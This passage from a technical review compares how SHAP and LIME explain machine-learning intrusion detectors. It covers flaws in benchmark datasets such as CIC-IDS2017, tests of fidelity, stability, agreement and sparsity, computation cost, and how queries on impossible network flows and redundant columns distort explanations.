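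SHAP therefore played no part in finding the contamination. The 99.9% result on the 49 remaining features doesn't show that the problem was fixed, because those features may carry the same giveaways in another form. The test was also easier than the paper's description suggests. Srisumrith and Sodsee describe training on the first four days of traffic and testing on the fifth, but their final test set contains almost exactly a tenth of every class (117 of 1,169 FTP password-guessing flows, 2,559 of 25,588 distributed denial-of-service flows). A random split would produce those proportions, unlike a split by day, and would put nearly identical flows from the same attack in both the training and test sets.

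### When an explanation describes the test bed

The shortcut in the botnet class is one example of a wider problem in benchmark datasets. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) inspected seven popular datasets for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), covering more than 65 types of attack, and found six kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
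| Too little variety | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 target one web page. In 97% of these flows the server returns about 11,595 bytes, a value that never occurs in the harmless traffic. |
| Features that give the answer away | In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and time-to-live features alone separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. |
| Wrong labels | CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, labels whole stages of its infiltration attack as harmless. |
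| Unclear labels | The "Generic" attack class in UNSW-NB15 consists mostly of lookups of internet names. |
| Failed attacks | The FTP password guessing in CIC-IDS2018 targets a closed port. |
| Artificial variety | More than 15% of TCP packets in CIC-IDS2017 are retransmissions, against a usual maximum of about 3%. |

Operating systems start the time-to-live counter at different values, so it partly reveals which operating system a machine runs. In UNSW-NB15, the attacked machines run a different mix of operating systems from the machines that receive harmless traffic. A SHAP chart with time-to-live at the top would describe the detector accurately but teach readers nothing about attacks, much like the snow in the wolf classifier.

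Such giveaways don't carry over to other networks. Flood and colleagues trained random forests on one feature at a time. In CIC-IDS2018, the feature Fwd Init Win Bytes, the amount of data the connecting computer first offers to accept, identified the denial-of-service tool Hulk almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, which contains the same kind of attack and the same feature, it identified no Hulk flows.

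They also reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets. Nearly all assumed the data contained no giveaway features, and only a few showed any sign that someone had looked at the raw traffic.

Engelen and colleagues found that 25.9% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 were only the last few packets of connections that CICFlowMeter, the program that built the flow records, had closed too early. They repaired the program and separated attacks that carried no data from real ones, which cut the web password-guessing class from 1,507 flows to 151. Researchers who explain detectors should at least use one of the corrected versions of the dataset.

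The corrections don't make the data resemble a company's own records, though. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the patched program lacks a standard active timeout, the setting that makes ordinary network equipment split a long connection into several records, so durations and totals for the same connection can differ between the benchmark and a real router. Corrections also can't add variety that the original attacks lacked.

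Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested how well detectors recognise families of attack they weren't trained on. He removed duplicate and contradictory flows from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and trained four detectors, with thresholds set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from the families in their training data. When he retrained them with one family left out at a time, the random forest caught an average of 76% of flows from the missing family, XGBoost 40%, and the two neural networks 26% and 23%. Zaro didn't compute explanations, but his results suggest that a global feature ranking for any of these detectors mostly describes how it recognises a few particular attacks, all recorded on one test network.

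### Choosing a smaller feature set

Some researchers use SHAP rankings to reduce the number of features, since a detector with fewer inputs needs less memory and time, which matters on small devices. Ahmed and colleagues selected their detector's 15 features using a random forest's importance scores and a statistical test, and used SHAP as a check. They then retrained the classifier on only the ten features that SHAP ranked highest.

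With ten features, accuracy was 96.8% of the full accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 and 93.1% of it on Edge-IIoTset. It is unclear whether "full" means the final detector or the network trained on every feature. Depending on which it is, accuracy with ten features was about 95% or 96% on CIC-IDS2017 and 85% or 88% on Edge-IIoTset. The error rate on CIC-IDS2017 rose from 1.8% or less to between 4% and 5%. About 80% of the flows in that dataset are harmless, so a classifier that labeled every flow harmless would be about 80% accurate.

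They call this a test of faithfulness, meaning whether SHAP found the features that the model really depends on. I think it is a weaker test than that, because a newly trained model that does well with ten features shows only that those features contain enough information to classify the dataset, not that the original model used them. Many other sets of ten might do just as well. In the same paper, a random forest with ten features chosen without SHAP reached 95.5% on CIC-IDS2017. They did not compare SHAP's ten features with ten picked at random.

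Other results, from feature sets chosen without SHAP, suggest that almost any reasonable selection works on this dataset. Srisumrith and Sodsee cut their 49 features to 34 with a method called MRMR, which favours features that are informative but don't repeat one another, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. A simpler statistical test, chi-squared, gave 99.91% with 34, 24 and 14 features.

Flood and colleagues compared LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks from 100 inputs, with a random forest that used only three: two measures of total size, plus duration. Both scored 99.7% on the CIC-IDS2017 denial-of-service data. High accuracy after trimming the inputs is therefore better evidence that the dataset is easy than that the feature ranking is good. A short list of features is still useful for saving computation, but not as a general guide to what gives attackers away.

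### Turning explanations into detection rules

Ahmed and colleagues call the conditions in a LIME explanation "directly actionable" rules and say that an analyst can turn their thresholds into firewall rules or alert conditions. They show the explanation of one CIC-IDS2017 flow that their detector classified as benign with a probability of 1.00. One of its conditions is "Flow IAT Min > 5.44", and the flow's value was 10.89.

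If LIME ran with its default quartile bins, 5.44 is the value that a quarter of the training flows exceeded, not the point at which the detector switches from "benign" to "attack". It would also change with the share of attacks in the training data, which Ahmed and colleagues altered by adding synthetic attack rows.

The unit is also unclear. The paper describes scaling every feature to between 0 and 1, which rules out both 5.44 and 10.89 as typical values. One of its formulas instead subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but on that scale an upper quartile can't be above about 1.7. If the figure is in microseconds, which CICFlowMeter uses for times, the threshold is about five millionths of a second. A firewall rule with the wrong unit would block nearly everything or nothing.

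The condition also doesn't identify what a firewall should block, because it supports "benign". The reversed rule, "block flows with a gap below 5.44", does not follow from LIME's explanation, and it could block ordinary downloads, which also send packets back to back. The shortest gap in a connection is only certain once the connection has ended, so a firewall could never confirm in time that a flow was safe.

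Ahmed and colleagues tested rules of this kind. They took the highest-weighted condition from each LIME explanation in a sample, kept the conditions that recurred most often, and applied each one alone to the held-out data. They report 91.3% precision and 88.7% recall on CIC-IDS2017, but don't say whether the "positive" class is benign traffic or attacks, which changes the meaning of both numbers. The table shows what each reading implies, assuming that 80% of the test flows are benign. The last column applies the same rates to the example network from the first section, which has 1,000,000 connections and 100 attacks a day.

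| "Positive" means | Attacks caught | Harmless flows flagged | Effect on the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 66% | 11% | Stops 66 attacks and blocks about 113,000 harmless connections |
| Attack | 89% | 2% | Stops 89 attacks and blocks about 21,000 harmless connections |

Since the example rule predicts "benign", the first row is probably the right one. Neither would be acceptable as a blocking rule.

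Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the held-out flows come from the same five days, attack tools and network as the training flows. An attacker could also adapt by adding a tiny delay between packets, which takes very little effort. Zaro counts packet timing among the 42 features that an attacker controls.

A weaker version of the proposal is reasonable. LIME conditions that recur across many alerts could be candidates for rules. Before relying on such a rule, someone would convert its conditions back to real units and run it against the organisation's own recorded traffic, raising alerts without blocking anything. The evidence for the rule would then come from that test, and LIME would only be the source of the idea.

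### Benchmarks and live traffic

None of the detectors and explanations described above ran on an organisation's live traffic.

- **Single alerts:** the worked examples come from CIC-IDS2017, Edge-IIoTset and the Mirai recording.
- **What a detector has learned:** the evidence comes from the Mirai recording and CIC-IDS2017.
- **Smaller feature sets and detection rules:** the evidence comes from CIC-IDS2017 and, for feature sets, also Edge-IIoTset.

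Ahmed and colleagues say they have not tested their system on a live network, and they list streaming data and changing traffic as open problems. Srisumrith and Sodsee rate their own system 9.1 out of 10 for deployment readiness, including 10 out of 10 for interpretability because they ran a SHAP analysis, but they add that results on one dataset don't prove it is ready everywhere. Liu and colleagues report experiments on what they call real-world datasets, which are closer to practice but don't test the system alongside analysts on live traffic.

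Network traffic can change enough within a working week to raise a detector's false alarm rate. Zaro trained three of his detectors on the earlier flows of CIC-IDS2017, a recording of one test network over a single working week, and tested them on the later flows. Their false alarm rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, which would add roughly 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day in the example network.

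## How do SHAP and LIME compare when tested on the same detector?

Readers can check an explanation of the three-feature detector invented earlier against its formula. Real detectors have no known correct explanation to check against, so researchers compare SHAP and LIME by testing for properties that a good explanation should have.

Arreche, Guntur and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on the same intrusion detectors in *E-XAI* (2024). They ran both methods through six tests, using seven kinds of model and three datasets: CIC-IDS2017, NSL-KDD and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, which includes features computed from live traffic. They concluded that both methods needed improvement before production use. In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), Arreche and Abdallah ran the same six tests on methods that use a neural network's internal workings,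 not just its output.

Later researchers kept most of these test names but changed some of their meanings. In *E-XAI*, "completeness" is the ability to produce a valid explanation for every sample. In *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026), it is how often the top features include one that an attacker has altered. "Efficiency" is speed in *E-XAI*, but in game theory it is the rule that the attributions add up to the output. A results table that lists only test names can therefore mislead readers.

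### What the tests measure

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation matches what the model does. A common test replaces the top-ranked features with typical values and measures the change in the classifier's score. In the invented detector, replacing bytes sent with its background value lowers the suspicious flow's score from 0.80 to 0.20, a drop of 0.60. Replacing one of the three features at random lowers the score by 0.37 on average, so an explanation that ranks bytes sent first does better than chance.

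LIME's R² is another measure of fidelity. *E-XAI* measures fidelity by removing the top features, retraining the detector and recording the loss in accuracy, but a retrained model can learn to use other columns that carry the same information.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when researchers explain the same row several times, or when they alter the row slightly and explain it again. A method with no randomness always passes the repeat test, even if its scores change a lot when the row is altered slightly.

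*Agreement* is how much the top features of two explanations overlap. Suppose SHAP's top five are bytes sent, duration, packets sent, destination port and packet length, while LIME's are bytes sent, duration, packets sent, time-to-live and reset packets. The lists share three of the seven features they contain in total, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, about 0.43. Some overlap happens by chance, especially when there are few features to choose from. Two random lists of ten drawn from 19 features share about five on average.

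*Sparsity* measures how few features account for most of the explanation. If eight of ten features score close to zero, an analyst has only two to examine. *Time per explanation* depends on the detector and the computer as much as on the method.

### Do the explanations match the model?

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used 60 days of real alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. Suricata, a detector that uses hand-written rules, raised the alerts, and people labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained an LSTM, a type of neural network, to make the same distinction, using 20,000 groups split evenly between the two labels. The network classified 99.6% of the test cases correctly. They then explained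 2,000 of its decisions with LIME, the DeepSHAP version of SHAP, and two other methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The main fidelity test replaces random groups of features with baseline values and checks whether the output falls most where the attributions are largest. Scores are correlations, with 1 being perfect. LIME scored 0.42, SHAP 0.40, integrated gradients 0.18 and DeepLIFT 0.76. The difference between LIME and SHAP is statistically significant, but with 2,000 alerts almost any difference would be, and both methods' scores varied from one alert to the next by far more than the gap between them. On monotonicity, which adds features back in order of importance and checks how the output responds, SHAP scored 64% and LIME 60%.

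DeepLIFT's lead is odd, since DeepSHAP is built on DeepLIFT. One possible reason is that DeepLIFT compares a row with a single reference input, while DeepSHAP averages over many background rows. If the test fills in values from that same reference input, it gives DeepLIFT an advantage that has little to do with how useful its explanations are.

SHAP scored much higher than LIME on faithfulness in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). The averages were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME on a neural network, 0.79 and 0.38 on a random forest, and 0.58 and 0.23 on XGBoost.

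Different fidelity measures can also disagree about the same method. In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, Alqahtani, Alakeel and Abuhaimed (2026) built a detector that averages the votes of bagged decision trees and LightGBM (a gradient-boosted tree library similar to XGBoost). They tested it on samples of 66,000 rows each from CICIoT2023, TON_IoT and Edge-IIoTset. Replacing the features that LIME ranked highest with their median values lowered the predicted probability by 0.46 to 0.71, while replacing the same number of random features lowered it by only 0.07 to 0.14. This is good evidence that LIME found features the model depends on.

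LIME's R² on the same detector was about 0.2, however, so its linear model missed some 80% of the variation in the scores around each row. Alqahtani and colleagues call fidelity "consistently high", which is fair for the deletion test but not for R². An analyst could reasonably use these explanations to choose which features to look at, but not to estimate how much the score would change if a feature had a different value.

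R² is also a poor basis for comparing LIME with SHAP, because KernelSHAP's attributions add up to the model's output by design, even when the explanation is poor. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison outside network security, KernelSHAP's error was essentially zero in all 3,240 explanations, while LIME's median R² was 0.545.

### Do they stay the same?

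Alqahtani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 200 rows and compared the top seven features from each run. The average Jaccard index was 0.53 on CICIoT2023, 0.36 on Edge-IIoTset and 0.21 on TON_IoT. Two runs on the same row shared about five of the seven features on CICIoT2023 but only two or three on TON_IoT, so an analyst who reopened a TON_IoT alert could see mostly different reasons for the same decision.

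LIME's unstable lists probably did so well in the deletion test because many of TON_IoT's 124 columns after preprocessing are redundant. Source bytes, source packets and source IP bytes, for instance, describe nearly the same thing. LIME can therefore pick different columns each time and still pick ones that affect the score.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing*, LIME's average repeatability was between 0.63 and 0.69 for the three kinds of detector, although it was a perfect 1.0 on two datasets until the researchers changed how LIME samples. SHAP scored 1.00 throughout because the versions used have no random step. KernelSHAP samples at random when there are many features, so it isn't automatically repeatable.

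Small changes to the input are a harder test for SHAP. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, the independent researcher Abdurrahman Tolay trained a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost to separate attacks from harmless traffic in CICIoT2023, and explained them with TreeSHAP. He changed nine traffic measurements, such as packet rate and average packet size, by amounts on the order of 1% of their normal spread. He kept only the altered rows where the model's decision stayed the same and its confidence changed by at most 0.05.

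| Model | Top-five Jaccard index, 1% nudge | Top-five Jaccard index, 2% nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Even XGBoost's score of 0.78 means that more than four of its top five features usually stayed in the top five. The sizes of the attributions were less stable, and for all three models they changed more for attacks, the cases that matter to people reading alerts, than for harmless traffic.

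Kalakoti and colleagues ran a similar test on LIME and SHAP. For each alert, they recorded the largest difference between its explanation and those of nearby alerts with the same predicted label. The average was 0.36 for LIME, 0.02 for SHAP and 0.0008 for DeepLIFT, where lower is better. Part of LIME's figure probably comes from sampling noise rather than changes in the input. The measure also depends on the size of the scores, so a method that produces small scores will look stable. But scale alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide between LIME and SHAP.

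### What happens after an attack on the input?

Munilla and Khammas compared KernelSHAP and LIME on random forest and neural network detectors for connected devices, using three kinds of neural network. Their datasets were Edge-IIoTset, N-BaIoT (traffic from nine commercial devices infected with botnet malware) and BoT-IoT (simulated smart-home devices under attack). They altered inputs with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest alteration that will make a neural network change its classification. DeepFool changed the classification of 80% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the network and dataset.

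For 100 samples from each dataset, they measured what share of the top ten features stayed the same after the attack. The last column here shows the overlap expected between two random lists of ten.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP | LIME | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The attack changed LIME's feature lists less than SHAP's on all three datasets. On BoT-IoT, SHAP's lists from before and after the attack overlapped no more than random lists would.

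These numbers may be unreliable. LIME's mean and confidence interval are identical to three decimals on Edge-IIoTset and BoT-IoT, two very different datasets, so one row is probably a copying error. Munilla and Khammas also write that SHAP changed less than LIME in all their robustness tests, which contradicts the figures above. And LIME's 0.85 on Edge-IIoTset is higher than Alqahtani and colleagues found when they repeated LIME on *unchanged* rows of that dataset, where two runs shared only about half of their top features. The detectors differ, which could explain the gap, but so could a fixed random seed, because LIME would then draw the same samples every time and its noise would not show up in the comparison.

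It is also unclear whether keeping the same list is good. DeepFool usually changed the model's decision, and an explanation of a different decision should probably look different. Default LIME uses wide bins, so a tiny change to the input often leaves its explanation the same even when the model has switched from "attack" to "benign", which may be why LIME was steady here.

SHAP did better on the other two comparisons. On every dataset, its top features overlapped more often than LIME's with the features DeepFool had changed, although a single shared feature was enough to count. Munilla and Khammas also added a meaningless feature to the training data and attacked the resulting models. LIME then ranked the fake feature at or near the top, while SHAP usually ranked it low. They count this against LIME, but the training was meant to let the model pick up the fake feature. If it did, LIME's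 high ranking would be accurate, and the fault would lie in the model. They did not run a deletion test on the fake feature, which would be needed to tell whether the model relied on it.

### How often do SHAP and LIME name the same features?

Alqahtani and colleagues compared each method's 15 most important features overall. SHAP and LIME shared nine on CICIoT2023, seven on Edge-IIoTset and three on TON_IoT, which gives Jaccard indices of 0.43, 0.30 and 0.11. Two random lists would share about five, four and two, so the agreement is only a little better than chance.

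The two methods may disagree partly because they explained different models. LIME explained the whole voting detector, while SHAP explained only its LightGBM half. A second comparison removes this problem by applying LIME to LightGBM alone. For one example of each traffic class, the researchers counted how many of LIME's top ten features were in SHAP's overall top 20.

| Dataset | LIME on the voting detector | LIME on LightGBM alone | Random choice |
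|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 | 56% | 54% | 43% |
| TON_IoT | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 49% | 29% | 34% |

Using the same model for both methods did not increase their agreement, which fell slightly below chance on Edge-IIoTset. These averages come from 8 to 15 examples per dataset. They also compare single decisions with an overall ranking, which hides features that matter for only a few flows. Still, it makes sense to check how much agreement chance would produce before treating agreement between SHAP and LIME as confirmation.

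Kalakoti and colleagues instead compared the explanations with analysts' judgment. Analysts at the Tallinn centre named five features they consider most useful for judging an alert, such as how often the same rule fires per day. On average, LIME's top five included 2.6 of them, SHAP's 2.4 and DeepLIFT's 3.4. This test favours methods that match the analysts' expectations, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the network had learned a shortcut.

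Another of their measures, the share of total attribution that falls on the analysts' features, isn't usable. A share should lie between 0 and 1, but DeepLIFT's averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25. The formula adds positive and negative scores, which can cancel, so the total it divides by can be close to zero.

### Which method gives the shorter explanation?

Munilla and Khammas rescaled the scores in each explanation from 0 to 1, then calculated the share of features that fell below each of a series of thresholds. A high share means the explanation is sparse, with a few features carrying most of the weight. SHAP was sparser than LIME in 8 of 12 pairings of model and dataset. These included all four pairings on Edge-IIoTset, where the margin was wide (0.92 against 0.54 for one network). Across the other two datasets, each method was sparser in four pairings, so most of SHAP's advantage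 comes from Edge-IIoTset.

SHAP's explanations were also sparser in the Tallinn experiment. Kalakoti and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when a few features dominate, and got 3.03 for LIME and 2.47 for SHAP. If they used natural logarithms, those figures correspond to attributions spread evenly over about 21 features for LIME and 12 for SHAP, out of roughly 40. Both are long lists for someone with a few minutes per alert.

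Software settings can also determine the result of this test, because LIME and recent versions of KernelSHAP keep only ten features by default. A short list isn't necessarily better, since it may leave out features that the model used.

### Is SHAP slower than LIME?

Older surveys tend to treat the comparison as settled. *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022), for example, describes LIME as similar to SHAP but "much faster". LIME is usually much faster than KernelSHAP, as shown by the number of classifier runs each needs to explain one flow with 80 features.

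| Method | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| LIME | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background rows | 220,800 |
| KernelSHAP, 10 background rows | 22,080 |
| KernelSHAP, 1 background row | 2,208 |
| TreeSHAP | None |

With 100 background rows, KernelSHAP runs the detector 44 times as often as LIME. Munilla and Khammas summarised their training data as ten cluster centres, which reduces the ratio to about four. With a single background row, KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than LIME, but its baseline is much cruder.

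TreeSHAP calculates its explanations from the trees themselves, without extra model runs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which covers a different field, notes that LIME takes more computation than TreeSHAP, especially when explaining many rows.

TreeSHAP can be slow, though. When Tolay timed it on 5,000 rows from CICIoT2023, XGBoost took 1.5 seconds, the decision tree 5.6 seconds and the random forest 701 seconds, or about 0.14 seconds per row. TreeSHAP's standard algorithm takes longer with more trees, more leaves per tree and, especially, deeper trees. The forest had 150 trees up to 20 levels deep, whereas XGBoost had 300 trees of at most eight levels. The forest's file was also 25 times as large. Tolay ran the tests on an ordinary PC, not on the small networked devices his paper is about, and he warns against assuming that the times would carry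 over.

At the rates Tolay measured, explaining the 134,000 alerts that the Illinois centre received on its busiest days would take 39 seconds with XGBoost and over five hours with the random forest. The earlier estimate for KernelSHAP, based on Kumar and Thing's timings on different hardware, was about 23 hours.

For a deep forest, LIME might even be faster than TreeSHAP. The random forest in Alqahtani and colleagues' experiments took 0.012 milliseconds per row when scoring in batches, so LIME's 5,000 predictions would take about 0.06 seconds, plus the time to fit the linear model. TreeSHAP took 0.14 seconds on Tolay's forest. The forests and the computers differ, so this shows only that either method could be faster. For boosted trees, TreeSHAP is clearly faster. The same estimate for LightGBM gives LIME 0.1 seconds per explanation, several hundred times as long as TreeSHAP took for XGBoost.

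Another way to save time is to explain fewer decisions. Tolay found that explaining only the flows that the model classified as attacks halved the work on a test set that was half attacks. But this leaves out missed attacks, which the model classified as harmless. He therefore lowered the threshold for explaining a flow until it also covered about 95% of missed attacks, which reduced the saving to 15% to 23%.

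That rule would produce a very large number of explanations on a real network, where nearly all traffic is harmless. Judging by Tolay's figures, it explains more than half of all harmless flows. On the example network with a million connections a day, that would be over 530,000 explanations, which would take about 21 hours to compute for the random forest and under three minutes for XGBoost. Explaining only the forest's alerts, around 2,400 a day, would take less than six minutes. The additional explanations would also help only if somebody read them, and few people in a security operations centre look at traffic that raised no alert.

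Explanations can also make the detector faster. Alqahtani and colleagues retrained their detector on the 15 features with the highest attributions, and it kept between 98.4% and 99.4% of its original macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all classes, so rare attacks count as much as common ones). The gain was largest on TON_IoT, where cutting 124 features to 15 reduced prediction time by 38% and shrank the model from 148 to 40 megabytes. On CICIoT2023, prediction time fell by only 8%. Like Ahmed and colleagues, they did not compare the chosen features with random ones.

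### Which results hold across studies?

| Study | Model and data | SHAP version | SHAP did better on | LIME did better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Neural network sorting real alerts from a university | DeepSHAP | Monotonicity, steadiness under small changes, sparsity | Fidelity correlation (barely), match with analysts' features |
| Munilla and Khammas | Random forest and three neural networks; Edge-IIoTset, N-BaIoT, BoT-IoT | KernelSHAP | Sparsity (8 of 12), overlap with attacked features, keeping a fake feature down | Keeping the same top ten after an attack |
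| Alqahtani and colleagues | Two tree-based models voting; CICIoT2023, TON_IoT, Edge-IIoTset | Exact SHAP, on the LightGBM half only | Not compared | Not compared; LIME beat random deletion but changed between runs |
| *Beyond Detection Accuracy* | Decision tree, random forest, XGBoost; CICIoT2023 | TreeSHAP | No LIME in the test; speed differed 476-fold between models | No LIME in the test |
| *Protocol-Aware Auditing* | Neural network, random forest, XGBoost; several benchmarks | Versions without randomness | Faithfulness, repeatability | Neither |

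DeepLIFT beat both SHAP and LIME on every test that Kalakoti and colleagues ran. It applies to neural networks but not to tree models.

The most consistent result is that LIME's top features change from run to run unless someone fixes its settings, while TreeSHAP's do not. In both studies that measured sparsity, SHAP's explanations were sparser than LIME's, though not for every model. TreeSHAP is also far faster than LIME on boosted trees.

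Whether SHAP or LIME has higher fidelity depends on the test and perhaps on the SHAP version. LIME and DeepSHAP were nearly equal in the Tallinn study, but SHAP was well ahead in *Protocol-Aware Auditing*. Which method is faster depends on whether SHAP is run as KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, so a paper that reports only "SHAP" omits the most important detail.

SHAP was more stable than LIME in the Tallinn study, but LIME was more stable under DeepFool. The difference may come from whether the model's decision changed. Kalakoti and colleagues compared alerts that received the same label, and SHAP's scores barely changed. DeepFool changed the label of most inputs, and SHAP's scores changed with the decision. That would be reasonable behaviour for an explanation, but neither study tested this reading directly. A direct test would alter all inputs by the same amount and compare the rows where the decision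 changed with the rows where it did not.

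## When do the explanations mislead?

SHAP and LIME can mislead even when the software works correctly. Most of the trouble comes from factors that the output doesn't show, such as which altered rows the detector scored, whether several columns carry the same information, and which flows served as the background. The rest comes from readers who conclude more from a valid score than it supports.

### Flows that cannot exist

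Neither method checks that the altered flows it scores could occur on a network. Mixing a TCP flow with a UDP background flow can produce a UDP flow with a reset flag, although only TCP has such flags. Drawing each column separately can produce a flow whose mean packet length exceeds its maximum. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from outside security, a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". The model still scores such rows, although it never trained on anything like them.

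Suppose a suspicious TCP flow contains a reset flag, and the background is one ordinary UDP flow. One detector raises its score from 0.10 to 0.90 when a flow uses TCP and contains a reset flag. Another raises its score by the same amount whenever the flag is present. The two detectors score every possible flow identically, but SHAP also evaluates them on an impossible one, a UDP flow with a reset flag. Their scores differ there, so SHAP explains the two detectors differently.

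| Row | Detector that checks both | Detector that checks only the flag |
|---|---|---|
| UDP, no reset flag | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TCP, no reset flag | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| UDP, reset flag (impossible) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| TCP, reset flag (the flow) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **SHAP score for protocol** | 0.40 | 0 |
| **SHAP score for reset flag** | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Each explanation describes its own detector correctly, but together they show the analyst a difference between the two detectors that can never appear on real traffic, which is what the analyst cares about.

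*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* proves a general version of this. It starts from rules that every valid flow obeys: durations cannot be negative, the maximum packet length is at least the mean, the mean is at least the minimum, and TCP flags are zero outside TCP. If two models give the same answers on all valid flows, an explanation method that queries only valid flows must explain both models identically. Given the same starting flow and random numbers, the method makes the same first query to both models and gets the same answer, so its second query is also the same, and so on to the end. The guarantee no longer holds if even one invalid query affects the result.

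"The same answers" refers to every quantity the method takes from the model. Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients as well as its scores, and two models can have equal scores on every valid flow but different gradients. The theorem ensures that the explanation doesn't depend on the model's behaviour outside the valid flows, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is good.

The same researchers then compared standard and protocol-aware explanations in 12 settings, training a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost on each of NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018. Protocol-aware LIME picks a protocol, draws flags and other categorical values from training flows that use it, and adds random noise to the numeric columns. It then repairs any values that still break a rule, for instance by setting TCP flags to zero in a UDP row. Protocol-aware KernelSHAP also repairs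 its mixed rows, but TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP received only a background of harmless flows, with no repair.

LIME's repeatability, the overlap between the top features from repeated runs, changed a lot:

| Settings | Standard LIME, average | Protocol-aware LIME, average |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018 (six settings) | 1.00 in every setting | 0.575 |
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 (six settings) | 0.31 | 0.58 |

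The researchers stress the first row, where perfect repeatability disappeared once LIME sampled differently. In the second row, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable in all six settings. LIME samples at random, so a perfect score across three kinds of model seems more likely to come from a fixed random seed, or some other feature of the set-up, than from a strength of the method. The paper doesn't report its seeds.

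Switching to protocol-aware LIME changed the sign of LIME's faithfulness score in 5 of the 12 settings, including all four with the neural network. This score is the correlation between a feature's attribution and the fall in the model's output when an average value replaces the feature. In four of the five settings the score went from positive to negative, with the largest change, from 0.49 to −0.30, on CIC-IDS2018. By this measure, protocol-aware LIME was often worse, but it was better on the random forest, where the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The test may be at fault, because putting averages into a few columns can create impossible flows, and an explanation built only from valid flows need not predict the model's behaviour on them.

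In the audit, LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the neural network detector on NSL-KDD. The correlation between their rankings was −0.137, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

They caution that protocol-aware LIME changed the sampling and added the repair at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. They also did not count how often the standard methods queried the classifier with impossible flows. The results are good evidence that explanations depend on the choice of queries, but weaker evidence that impossible flows made the explanations misleading.

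Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, counted unrealistic samples, though in US census records. A test for unusual rows flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, against 10.1% of real records. Standard LIME was also compared with a version that drew its samples from the 150 most similar real records. The two named different top features in 90% of cases, and standard LIME's error on nearby real records was 2.7 times as large. Their samples also differed in how far they were from the record being explained, so implausible combinations of values may explain only part of these differences.

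In another of Burger's tests, adding Gaussian noise to five numeric columns made about 73% of samples impossible, mostly by creating negative amounts of money. If a person's capital gains and losses are both zero, the noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help. Flow records have many columns that are usually zero, such as counts of rare flags, so this noise would make nearly every row impossible. LIME's default bins avoid negative values but still allow impossible combinations across columns.

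Confining the queries to valid flows makes the explanations slower. In the audit's prototype, a protocol-aware LIME explanation took about 1.7 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the standard version. A row that obeys every rule may still describe a flow that no real computer would send, and the audit did not test for this.

### Two columns that measure the same thing

Flow records often contain redundant columns. CIC-IDS2017 includes "Fwd Header Length" twice, and *Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* (2024) describes removing the duplicate. *rCamInspector* (2025) defines this column as the total bytes used for headers in the forward direction. Other columns in the dataset nearly duplicate one another. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) found strong correlations among packet counts and byte totals, and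 treated pairs with a correlation above 0.95 as candidates for removal.

If the invented detector is given a second byte counter that always equals the first, it can use the first counter, the second, or their average without changing its score for any real flow.

| What the detector reads, and how SHAP treats the counters | First byte counter | Second byte counter | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
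| First counter only, ordinary SHAP | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second counter only, ordinary SHAP | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average of both, ordinary SHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Any of these, conditional SHAP | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Any of these, counters scored as a group | 0.40 together | (same group) | 0.30 |

In the third row, the number of connections ranks first, although the volume of data has more effect on the detector's output. A manager who saw only the top feature would reach the wrong conclusion. LIME also varies the two counters separately, so its scores depend in the same way on which one the detector happens to use.

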